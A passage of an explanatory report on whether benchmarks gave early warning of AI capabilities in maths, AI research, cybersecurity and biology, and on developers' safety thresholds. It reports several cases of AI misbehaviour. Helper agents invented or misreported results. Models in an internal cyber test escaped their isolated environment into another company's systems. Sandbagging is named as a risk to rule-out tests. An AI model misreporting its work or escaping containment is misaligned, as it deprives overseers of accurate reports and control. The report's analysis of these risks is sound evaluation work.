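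| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47–271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154–249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The attempts cost more than $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 for each of the five problems solved. Spending about ten times as much raised the number of solutions from two to five. AI companies seldom disclose how many problems they tried before announcing a success, so outsiders cannot calculate the cost per solution for their most famous results.

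Epoch AI also has a set of open problems whose solutions a program can check. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that the first one AI solved was a 2019 conjecture that the people who proposed it had tried and failed to prove several times. Such a test is hard to maintain. According to the set's change log, Epoch AI removed two problems because the checking programs might not recognise a correct solution, and another because it turned out not to be notable enough. In June 2026 it stopped displaying failed attempts on its website, which makes it harder to judge how often AI succeeds.

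Assigning credit was also difficult. In August, people working with AI solved a problem about a symmetry group called M23, and one of them said it would be practically impossible to separate the human reasoning from the AI's. Epoch AI first counted this as a human solution. In September it introduced a "human + AI" label for problems that people probably wouldn't have solved without AI, and suggested treating these as AI solutions in analyses with only two categories. A labelling policy can therefore change the recorded date when AI first solved a given kind of problem.

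### AI research that a program can score

In AI research, an open-ended test suggested weaker AI capabilities than the benchmarks did. This matters because many forecasts of very rapid AI progress assume that AI systems will soon do the research themselves.

Most tests in this field give the agent a number to improve. Kirgis and colleagues survey many of them. RE-Bench compares agents with human experts on seven machine-learning engineering problems under time limits. PostTrainBench gives an agent a small language model and a fixed amount of time to train it to answer questions better. For the Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher, published in April 2026, Anthropic had a group of agents look for better ways to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. The agents reportedly did better than a limited human effort. A month later, the company Prime Intellect reported that agents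 had beaten its human baseline at training a small language model quickly.

These successes show that agents can search well when a program measures their progress. Researchers often have no such program. They have to choose a question worth testing, decide what would count as evidence and notice when an idea has failed.

Some developers had already tried to test this by submitting AI-written papers to conferences. In 2025, the company Sakana entered three papers by its AI Scientist-v2 in a workshop, where reviewers gave one a score above the acceptance threshold. The same year, a larger conference accepted a paper from a system called Zochi, although people helped prepare the manuscript. If these count as open-ended tests, they arguably gave a positive signal a year before the Weak-to-Strong result.

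Peer review is unreliable, though. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, twice had two committees review the same papers. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if they had been reviewed again.

### The shadow evaluations

For its second experiment, published in August 2026, the CRUX team found two papers that their authors had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public, and gave an agent the main research question of each. The original authors, who knew the question very well, then graded the agent's paper in place of conference reviewers. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation because the agent works on the same question as the researchers without seeing their work.

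One question was whether a language model's personality traits can be measured and controlled by changing its weights. For the other, the agent had to design an alarm for TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The alarm had to go off when new data made TabPFN less accurate, but not when the data had changed harmlessly. The authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches and helped set the budgets.

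The agent was Claude Opus 4.8, running in OpenClaw with web access. For each question it had $3,000 in API credits, separate credits for graphics processors, and six days, including a 24-hour extension. It could start helper agents and send drafts to three outside reviewing tools and to an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper. The team stepped in to fix a bug in OpenClaw, to extend the deadline, and to ask for clearer writing.

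| Criterion | Personality paper | TabPFN paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |

The agents handled the engineering well. They read the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Before the experiment, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The authors thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and much like their own, and they found a few minor results interesting.

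Kirgis and colleagues trace the rejections to five failures. The most damaging was probably poor judgment about what good research requires. The TabPFN agent tried and rejected six approaches within 14 hours, using small tests with artificial changes to the data. It then wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the intended kind could work. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

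The agents also lacked creativity once their first ideas failed. Their own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds of revision, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts made later, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They did not backtrack effectively either. When the TabPFN agent gave up on its last approach, it had about 110 hours left and could have started a helper agent with no memory of the failures, but it never went back to look for a new approach.

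The agents also used their resources poorly. They left API credits unspent, and one declared its paper finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected it again. Finally, the agents drifted from their instructions. The personality agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. Both final papers ran onto a tenth page despite a nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

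The task may partly explain this. The agents had to produce a paper and could not report that they had found nothing worth publishing, which may have pushed them toward papers about negative results. The team found no sign that the agents had hidden or distorted experiments to make a paper look better. Helper agents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught it each time.

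To test whether OpenClaw caused the failures, the team repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. Most of the same failures appeared, but this agent spent its money too quickly, the opposite of the first agent's problem. It used up its $3,000 in just over two days, spending most of it on trying out ideas and leaving only a few hundred dollars for writing. It did find a dataset with real changes in it, which the first agent had hardly used.

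### Reviewers and researchers with a stake

The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had spent months answering the same questions in their own way. Either fact could have made them harsher. Stephan Rabanser, a member of the core team that ran the experiment, also co-authored the original TabPFN paper.

Bias alone probably doesn't explain the rejections, because the AI reviewer raised many of the same objections and the papers broke basic rules. But the AI reviewer was milder, usually giving a "weak reject", and one outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts. Since both papers were bad, the experiment can't show whether the AI reviewers can tell good research from bad or simply reject most papers.

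The experiment shows that these agents fell well short of the standard of a top conference, but not how they compare with a person under the same limits. The original authors had months and far more computing power, though the agents had to answer only one question from each paper. A skilled researcher with six days might also have written something that NeurIPS would reject.

Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that their views could have affected how they chose the questions and read the logs, since some of the core team are known for arguing that AI is unlikely to improve itself into runaway superintelligence any time soon. They recruited collaborators who disagree with them and published the reviews and many of the logs. The collaborators still differ on whether the agents lacked creativity or became locked into their early conclusions. Before seeing any results, they had given the agents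 a median 30% chance of a "weak accept" or better, so the rejections were not very surprising.

In their essay for AI as Normal Technology, the team's leaders argue that progress on tasks a program can score won't be enough for explosive progress. They appeal to Amdahl's law, a formula from computing. If AI makes a share *f* of the work *s* times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole speeds up by

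1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If half of the work becomes 100 times faster, the whole becomes only about twice as fast, and if 90% of it does, the whole becomes about nine times as fast. The argument therefore depends on how much of AI research is open-ended, and two papers aren't enough to establish that. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the work at leading companies is improving well-defined numbers.

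### Research inside the AI companies

Besides fixed benchmarks and close readings of single runs, there is evidence from companies' real research work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported how often the company's agents finished tasks set by its researchers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarises the estimates. The success rate without human help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours.

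OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. If researchers had at first delegated only the coding, and watching training runs had later grown to 39% of their requests, overall success would have risen from 25% to 46% without any improvement in the agents. The real increase is probably due to both better agents and better choices of what to delegate, since the models also improved greatly over those months.

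The report's interviews are partly consistent with the shadow evaluations. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), researchers still criticised the agents' judgment and complained of "AI slop". When asked about specific ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited people with them. But they said Codex had helped generate key insights about pre-training for GPT-6.2 Astra, and one had "no confidence" that researchers would keep their advantage in ideas.

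The shadow evaluations tested Claude Opus 4.8 and, on one question, GPT-5.6 Sol. The interviews suggest newer models may already be better at the part of research where those agents failed. But the interviews describe people working with agents, and helping to produce an insight is much easier than choosing a question and carrying out a whole project alone.

Evidence from Anthropic has a similar limitation. The Rundown AI reports that METR found Anthropic's models improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and thought AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. Both findings could be true even if open-ended research lags behind. Anthropic also estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. However, "led" means doing most of a task under human supervision, and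 Claude provided some of the ratings behind the estimate.

In the spring of 2026, the scored tasks gave an early warning that agents could speed up parts of AI research, and the company figures suggest that this warning was right. The August experiment gave good reason to doubt the further conclusion that agents could run a research project alone.

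## Evidence from cybersecurity and biology

Checking a security flaw is usually much easier than finding one. If an agent reports that a file crashes a browser, anyone with the same version can confirm this by opening it. Laboratory skill is harder to check because someone has to carry out the procedure, which may take weeks. In cybersecurity, real-world results have roughly kept pace with benchmarks. In biology, models beat experts on written tests, but a later laboratory trial found no clear benefit from AI.

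Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes vulnerability discovery, which is finding a weakness in software, from exploit development, which is turning a known weakness into something an attacker can use, such as a way to run code on someone else's machine. People often confuse the two. An attack needs both, and AI systems became good at them at different times.

### Planted flaws and real ones

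Many cybersecurity benchmarks consist of capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a deliberately weak system and retrieve hidden text. Cybench, a public benchmark from 2024, has 40 of these, taken from four competitions. The AI Security Institute has its own set, and no model could solve the expert-level challenges in it before April 2025, according to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

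AI systems have found real software flaws. Google's agent Naptime first set a record on Meta's CyberSecEval 2 benchmarks. In October 2024, its successor, Big Sleep, found an exploitable flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine (Google Project Zero, 2024). SQLite's developers fixed it the same day, before it reached an official release. In July 2025, Google Cloud said Big Sleep had helped identify another SQLite flaw just before attackers were going to use it, although Google's threat analysts supplied part of the information.

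The first sign at Google came from a benchmark, but the SQLite discovery came about six months before any model solved an expert-level challenge in AISI's tests. Google had built a special scaffold for the task, which may explain some of that lead.

The AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, produced both benchmark-style and real-world evidence. According to *SoK* (2026), an analysis of the contest, the competing systems worked without human help. The organisers planted flaws in real open-source programs, but the systems could also find genuine ones. DARPA (2024) reported that in the August 2024 semifinal, the systems found 22 planted flaws and one real bug, in SQLite. A year later, according to DARPA, the finalists found 54 planted flaws and 18 real ones, and wrote 11 patches for real flaws.

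The counts of planted and real flaws found rose together, so neither gave an earlier warning. The planted flaws gave the more precise measurement, because the organisers knew the final contained 70 and could calculate that the systems had found 77%. Nobody knows how many real flaws the programs contained. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* reports a cost of about $152 per successful task, an early sign that this kind of work could become cheap.

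### Firefox

By late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 was close to solving all of CyberGym, a benchmark in which models try to reproduce 1,507 known flaws in open-source software. This led Anthropic to start looking for flaws in Firefox, as Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues describe in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security* (2026). The team first had Opus 4.6 look for old flaws in old versions of Firefox. It did well, but its training data might have included some of them, so the team had it search the current version instead.

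The model reported its first new flaw after 20 minutes. Over two weeks, the team scanned nearly 6,000 files and sent 112 reports to Mozilla, which makes Firefox. The reports led to 22 recognised vulnerabilities. Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it fixed in 2025.

People did much of the checking. Three Anthropic researchers confirmed the first flaw, and Mozilla's staff then offered to sort through the rest. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues note in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (2026) that every report described a real bug, but many did not count as separate security flaws. Counting confirmed bugs would therefore have made the model look several times better at finding vulnerabilities than it was.

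Opus 4.6 was much worse at exploiting the flaws it had found than at finding them. It succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000, and only in a test environment without some of the browser's normal defences. Most benchmarks would have recorded a success rate that low as roughly zero. Ben Asher and colleagues nevertheless wrote on 6 March that this gap was unlikely to last very long.

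The team was proved right within about a month. But Anthropic was already testing its next model around that time, so the team may have had more evidence than two crude exploits.

### How large the step to Mythos Preview was

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and restricted access to it because of its cybersecurity abilities. Carlini and colleagues had done much of their testing on real software because the model mostly saturated the company's usual benchmarks. No public test of exploit development was hard enough either, according to *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). Two new tests, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, appeared over the following weeks. The table compares Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6, which was two months older.

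| Measure | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench, challenges solved | 100% | 100% |
| CyberGym, known flaws reproduced | 67% | 83% |
| AISI's simulated attack, average steps out of 32 | 16 | 22 |
| Working exploits for Firefox 147 | 2 | 181 |
| ExploitGym, successes out of 898 | 15 | 157 |
| ExploitBench, full exploits out of 41 | 0 | 21 |
| New Firefox vulnerabilities found | 22 | 271 |

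Cybench didn't show the improvement at all. CyberGym showed some of it, although Opus 4.6's score of 67% is surprisingly low if its predecessor had already nearly solved the benchmark. The scoring probably explains this. Epoch AI notes that leading models can crash the program in over 95% of the tasks, but a crash counts only if it comes from the right flaw. Epoch AI suspects the instructions don't make this clear, so the benchmark may have been nearly saturated at a score well below 100%.

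The most dramatic difference in the table, between 2 and 181 Firefox exploits, comes from a test that is closer to a benchmark than to an open-world evaluation. Anthropic explains in its system card for Mythos Preview that it had turned the earlier Firefox experiment into a fixed test. The model gets five attempts at each of 50 groups of crashes and can earn partial credit. If the 181 successes come from those 250 attempts, the success rate is about 72%.

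Nearly all the successful attempts used the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed those two, Mythos Preview still did better than earlier models. In total, it could exploit four distinct flaws, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and not reliably. The jump from 2 to 181 is therefore mostly a gain in reliability, with a smaller gain in the range of exploitable flaws.

Anthropic also had a private benchmark that was far from saturated. It runs models on about 7,000 entry points in open-source programs and grades the worst crash they cause on a five-level scale. Opus 4.6 reached the third level once, while Mythos Preview reached the fifth level, which means complete control of the program, on ten targets.

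The AI Security Institute (AISI) published its results soon after the announcement. AISI tests models on simulated company networks called cyber ranges. One of these, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model had completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten.

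Saturated benchmarks hid the gain in capability, but harder ones showed it at about the same time as the search for real flaws. ExploitBench and ExploitGym became public a few weeks later. Both showed the gain with the same model, so the delay came from building the benchmarks, as with MirrorCode.

Epoch AI combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit development, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Extending the trend would have given useful notice that a model as good as Mythos Preview was coming, but would have predicted it for about November 2026, more than half a year too late.

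AISI had a similar experience measuring models' time horizon, the length of cyber tasks they complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, partly because without a limit the models succeed too often for it to calculate a time horizon. Even with the limit, Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks on every attempt.

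### More flaws, or more searching?

It is less clear that Mythos Preview was a large advance in finding flaws. The number of flaws an organisation finds depends on how hard it searches, and Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits for the search. Mozilla found 271 vulnerabilities with Mythos Preview and 22 with Opus 4.6, but those totals don't show how many Opus 4.6 would have found with the same budget.

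A search for flaws in the operating system OpenBSD shows how much the number of attempts can matter. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview on it about 1,000 times, for under $20,000 in total, and found a 27-year-old flaw. The run that found it cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. To show that an older model lacked this ability, someone would have to give it the same number of runs.

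Epoch AI cites some evidence that older models were already good at finding software flaws. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, had reportedly used several AI tools before they got results from Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was much better than the earlier tools. The security company AISLE says that even small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic publicised, although recognising a known flaw is probably easier than finding it unaided. In *Introducing Project Glasswing*, written for the Linux Foundation, Zemlin (2026) dates a big leap in AI coding ability to late autumn 2025 and says reports of AI finding hidden flaws followed.

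The count of real flaws may therefore have overstated the improvement in finding flaws, while saturated benchmarks hid the improvement in exploiting them. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's main advantages in finding flaws were fewer false alarms and better judgment about which flaws matter, which could still save people a lot of time.

### Unplanned evidence

AISI's ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so they can't show whether a model could attack a well-protected organisation. According to CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models in an internal cybersecurity test had left their isolated environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, and similar incidents at other developers later came to light.

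These accidents were an early warning in that they revealed an ability before it was in common use. They also involved real systems, so they are hard to dismiss as artefacts of a simulation. But nobody chose the task, limited the damage in advance or counted the times a model tried and failed. The accidents also came after the planned tests. AISI had seen a model complete both of its simulated attacks by May, so anyone who followed the results from the ranges had about two months' notice that models could carry out a long attack.

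In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from very low to low, citing the greater uncertainty that the incidents created.

### What the warning bought

Kapoor and colleagues had suggested that Anthropic's work on AI-discovered vulnerabilities could lead organisations to adopt AI quickly for defence. Anthropic tried to bring this about through Project Glasswing, giving about 50 organisations, including Mozilla, Cloudflare and Cisco, access to Mythos Preview so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar models.

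Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in the first month. Epoch AI found that 21 major organisations publicly disclosed more than 3.5 times as many serious vulnerabilities in June as in any month before the announcement. Some of the increase may come from greater interest in looking for flaws and from a similar programme that OpenAI had started. This hardly matters for defence, since getting organisations to look harder was part of the aim.

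Repairs have been slower in open-source software, where volunteers often do the work. Anthropic's figures for 22 May appear in a message on the Openwall mailing list (Openwall, 2026), and those for 2 November are on the company's dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to open-source projects | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
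| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of patched flaws doubled, but the backlog tripled. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. The true number of patches is probably higher, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it.

*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, is harsher, comparing 37,966 findings with only 217 fixes. Most of those findings are candidates that Anthropic hasn't yet reported to anyone, so maintainers could hardly have fixed them. The 217 also comes from Anthropic's list of individual findings, while the dashboard counts 629 patches. The 12% in the table is a fairer figure, though still low after seven months.

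VulnCheck reports that the list marked only two findings as duplicates in September, but 1,670 by November. VulnCheck thinks that the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to find and fix the flaw first. If that explains many of the duplicates, other people are already finding the same flaws, and the head start is shrinking. VulnCheck also reports that curl's maintainers rejected 19 of 34 reports from a newer Anthropic scanning service, which leaves more of the checking to them.

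Companies have patched their own code faster. In three weeks, they used Claude Opus 4.7, a generally available model, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities, more than three times the number of patches the open-source programme recorded in seven months. The figures cover different kinds of flaws, but they suggest that having someone available to make repairs matters more than having the most powerful model.

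None of this evidence shows how many attacks the early access prevented. Of the 442 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic, it knows of only two that attackers have exploited. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that the danger was overstated, but its count would not include attacks that a patch prevented.

The head start also varied by task. By May, GPT-5.5 had completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, as many as the first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested. Mythos Preview kept a clearer lead in exploit development. Cheng and colleagues predicted on 22 May that models at its level would be widely available in six to twelve months, or between November 2026 and May 2027. If they were right, Glasswing's partners had seven to thirteen months from the April announcement to prepare.

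### Written tests and a laboratory trial

In biology, the first warning came from benchmarks. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a 2025 benchmark of written questions, leading models outscored expert virologists. CSIS, a policy research centre in Washington, reports that AISI found models outscoring experts that year in a variety of biology and chemistry tests, and that models also beat experts at some kinds of laboratory troubleshooting.

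The danger from a model depends on what people can do with its help, while its written answers show only what it knows. Uplift studies test this by comparing people who use AI with people who don't. In one study that CSIS describes, non-experts had to write a plan for a difficult virology procedure. Those with a leading AI model had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible plan as those with only the internet.

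Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so 4.7 times the odds does not mean 4.7 times the chance of success. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, their odds would be 0.25. Multiplying by 4.7 gives odds of about 1.18, or a success rate of 54%.

A randomised trial reported in 2026 had 153 participants do the laboratory work and tested whether AI models from mid-2025 helped them complete a procedure with several stages. The models had no significant effect. CSIS doesn't give a confidence interval, which matters because a trial of this size could miss a fairly large effect.

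Suppose the 153 participants were split evenly and 10% of each group completed the procedure. The 95% confidence interval for the difference would extend about 9.5 percentage points in either direction, so the result would be compatible with AI nearly doubling the completion rate or making success very rare. It would not be compatible with an effect as large as the one on written plans, where the odds were multiplied by 4.7. An effect of that size would raise a 10% completion rate to about 34%, which the trial would very probably detect.

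### A false alarm or an early one

The benchmark measured knowledge, and people took the result as a sign that AI would soon help novices do dangerous work. On one reading, this was a false alarm, because researchers found no clear benefit when they tested something closer to that work. Laboratory work depends on materials, equipment and manual skill, and a model that answers questions well may help little with any of these.

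The other reading is that the warning was correct but early. The trial tested models that are now well over a year old. Its main measure was also all-or-nothing, like the 20-step jobs discussed earlier. If a procedure had five independent stages and AI raised the chance of success at each from 60% to 65%, completion would rise only from about 8% to 12%. The trial would almost certainly fail to detect that increase.

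Repeating the trial with current models and reporting success at each stage would help show whether the benchmark was an early warning or a false alarm. It would look like an early warning if AI helped people at individual stages but few finished. The case for a false alarm would be much stronger if AI made no difference even at those stages. The existing trial is good evidence against a very large effect from mid-2025 models, but weak evidence about smaller effects or newer models.

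The answer also depends on whose use of AI an evaluation measures. CSIS describes research from August 2026 in which AI models generated thousands of candidate genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Researchers made and tested nearly 300, and 16 worked. This suggests that AI can add to what a well-equipped laboratory can already do, but not that an untrained person could do the same, because the work required specialised models, expert staff and extensive laboratory screening. A trial that measures how much AI helps people without such resources could miss the benefit to laboratories that have them.

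### Why the order differs

A software benchmark can be almost the same as the real job. In both, the agent works on actual code in an ordinary computing environment, and a program can often check the result. CSIS says that AI training favours skills that are easy to check, which fits Jason Wei's argument about verification. Progress on benchmarks therefore carries over quickly to real software, which is sometimes itself the hardest benchmark available.

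Repeating a test is also much cheaper in cybersecurity than in biology. The OpenBSD search cost less than $20 a run, and evaluators can run the next model on the same software as soon as they have access to it. In a laboratory trial, each new comparison needs trained staff, materials and many participants, and developers may have replaced the tested models by the time the results come out. Biology benchmarks will therefore tend to indicate new capabilities before laboratory trials do, though what they indicate may be wrong.

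Evidence about novices shows the same contrast. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find and exploit a serious flaw overnight, and had a working exploit the next morning. This is an anecdote, with no comparison group or count of failures. But researchers could finish a controlled study of how much a model helps novices with such tasks within days, and repeat it with each new model.

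Even in software, only part of the work is easy to check. A program can confirm a crash, but people usually decide how serious the flaw is and whether a repair will break something else. Of the 6,376 candidate flaws that outside security firms had reviewed for Anthropic by November, 94% were genuine. More than 31,000 others had not been through that review.

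## How developers judge dangerous capabilities when their tests are saturated

Before releasing a powerful model, a developer usually wants to show that it can't do certain things, such as guide a novice through making a biological weapon. The published app and the Firefox exploits are almost no help with this, because they are examples of what AI systems can do.

### Ruling a capability in and ruling it out

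Evaluators rule a capability in when they show that a model has it, and rule it out when they show that the model doesn't. A rule-out test uses a task that is easier than the dangerous one. For example, an AI system that could replace an AI researcher could also repair a broken training program, so a model that can't repair the program can't replace the researcher. This reasoning holds only if the evaluators got the model's best performance and the model wasn't sandbagging, which means failing on purpose.

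A model's success at repairing a program is little evidence that it is dangerous, because many systems that can make the repair couldn't do the rest of a dangerous task. But when a model passes every test of this kind, the developer no longer has evidence that it is safe, even though nobody has shown that it is dangerous.

The Frontier Model Forum describes three ways to show that a model's risk is low. A developer can show that the model is weaker than an earlier one it considers safe enough, but this works only for models that lag behind the leading ones. It can show that the model does not remove a bottleneck that experts think stops most attackers, such as the laboratory skill needed for biological weapons. Or it can have people simulate much of an attack with and without the model, and measure the difference.

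Failed open-world runs could in principle rule out a capability, but evaluators would need far too many of them. To be 95% confident that a success rate is below 1%, they would need 299 failures in a row. At $1,000 a run, that would cost about $300,000, and the result would apply only to the scaffold and budget tested.

### Thresholds and alert levels

Several developers have published safety frameworks, which name the capabilities that would make a model too risky without strong safeguards. Some frameworks require particular safeguards for a model that reaches a capability threshold, while under others the developer also assesses the risk that remains once safeguards are in place.

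The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability levels. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and OpenAI must have safeguards before releasing it. A "Critical" model could open new routes to severe harm, and needs safeguards even during development. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines Critical Capability Levels and sets an alert threshold below them. When Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks in 2025, Google took this to mean that a revised model might reach the critical level within a few months.

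An alert level has to be far enough below the danger threshold that models won't cross the threshold before the next round of tests. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, set this margin at a sixfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) and required new tests after every fourfold increase, so a model that just missed the alert level in one round should still be below the danger threshold in the next. In its first framework, from 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning.

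Anthropic seems to have chosen a sixfold margin mainly because six is somewhat more than four, not because anyone had measured how fast dangerous abilities grow. Such a margin also works only if the tests can detect a capability that far ahead. Using their fine-tuning method, Snell and colleagues could predict a capability only 1.9 to 4.3 times ahead in compute.

Anthropic has since moved toward thresholds that describe effects. Its early-warning threshold for automated AI research is now AI speeding up progress by about a factor of two. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists changes to this threshold and the one for new biological and chemical weapons. The weapons threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" attackers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It now covers AI that could "functionally substitute"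 for scarce human expertise.

Anthropic says its models may give relevant attackers significant help but don't meet the new threshold. They might well have met it under the old wording. There is a case for the change, since "significantly help" is vague. But a threshold is much less useful as a commitment if the developer can reword it when its models get close.

### The survey of 16 researchers

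In February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 had reached AI Safety Level 4 (ASL-4), which calls for stricter safeguards. For AI research, the criterion was whether the model could do all the work of an entry-level, remote researcher. Earlier models had failed enough of Anthropic's tests to rule this out, but Opus 4.6 saturated them. Anthropic therefore asked 16 of its researchers whether the model met the criterion, and they said no. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as very low.

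METR (2026) reviewed that part of the report and said in May that the survey was weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse answer options and the framing of its questions. People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. METR had previously found that programmers believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no.

If all 16 had answered no and were a random sample of Anthropic's researchers, the share who would say yes could still be as high as 17%, at 95% confidence. With 15 answers the figure is 18%, so the missing answer hardly matters statistically. It matters more for trust in the survey, because so few answers are easy to count correctly. The calculation also covers only what researchers believe, and a larger survey wouldn't correct the error if they all underestimate the model in the same way.

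METR pointed out that AI could speed up research substantially long before it could do all of the work. A researcher could get twice as much done with Opus 4.6's help and still truthfully say that it couldn't replace a junior colleague.

METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but based on other evidence. METR had tested Opus 4.6, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated any key field of research. The lack of such reports is reasonable evidence, because people would probably have noticed. But this evidence accumulates only after a release, and METR's review came three months too late to inform the release of Opus 4.6. A lack of public reports is even less useful for judging models that are never released, such as the one that Anthropic's August report calls Model 2.

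### Why harder benchmarks may not keep up

METR's own tasks were becoming too easy at about the same time. Opus 4.6 succeeded at more than 80% of the tasks METR uses to estimate time horizons, and the best models could reliably do all but a dozen or so. With so few hard tasks left, METR's 12-hour estimate of Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon had an upper confidence limit of 60 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives that limit as 66 hours.

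The upper limit is so high because it depends on failures at long tasks. When a model fails hardly any of them, its results would be almost the same whether its true horizon was 12 hours or 60. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that the human times for the longest tasks are more often guesses than measurements. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that horizon estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with that set of tasks.

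A METR researcher, writing in a personal capacity in early 2026, argued that benchmarks in general were becoming unable to set an upper limit on what models can do. If METR added 50 tasks that each take a person 32 hours and timed two people on each, the timing would take 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost more than a million dollars, not counting the work of designing the tasks. The researcher expected that by mid-2027, if progress continued at the same rate, no benchmark from 2026 or earlier could rule out dangerous capabilities.

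Time is probably a bigger obstacle than cost, since Anthropic alone committed up to $100 million in credits to the search for software flaws. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts the doubling time on METR's original plot at four months. If the new tasks took six months to build, a 12-hour horizon would grow to about 34 hours in that time, already longer than the tasks. A hundred specialists could do all the timing in about a week, but designing and checking such long tasks is much harder to speed up.

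METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that measuring these capabilities is becoming more difficult. One of the new tasks required models to design evaluations of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. The staff still rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of work, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

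Tasks like these leave models room to improve, so they can still help rule out dangerous capabilities. But their scores depend on people's judgment, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on them to remain hard to establish.

### What later assessments relied on

Anthropic said in April that Claude Mythos Preview had saturated many of the company's most objective evaluations. Assessments of later models have used a mix of evidence, most of it less direct.

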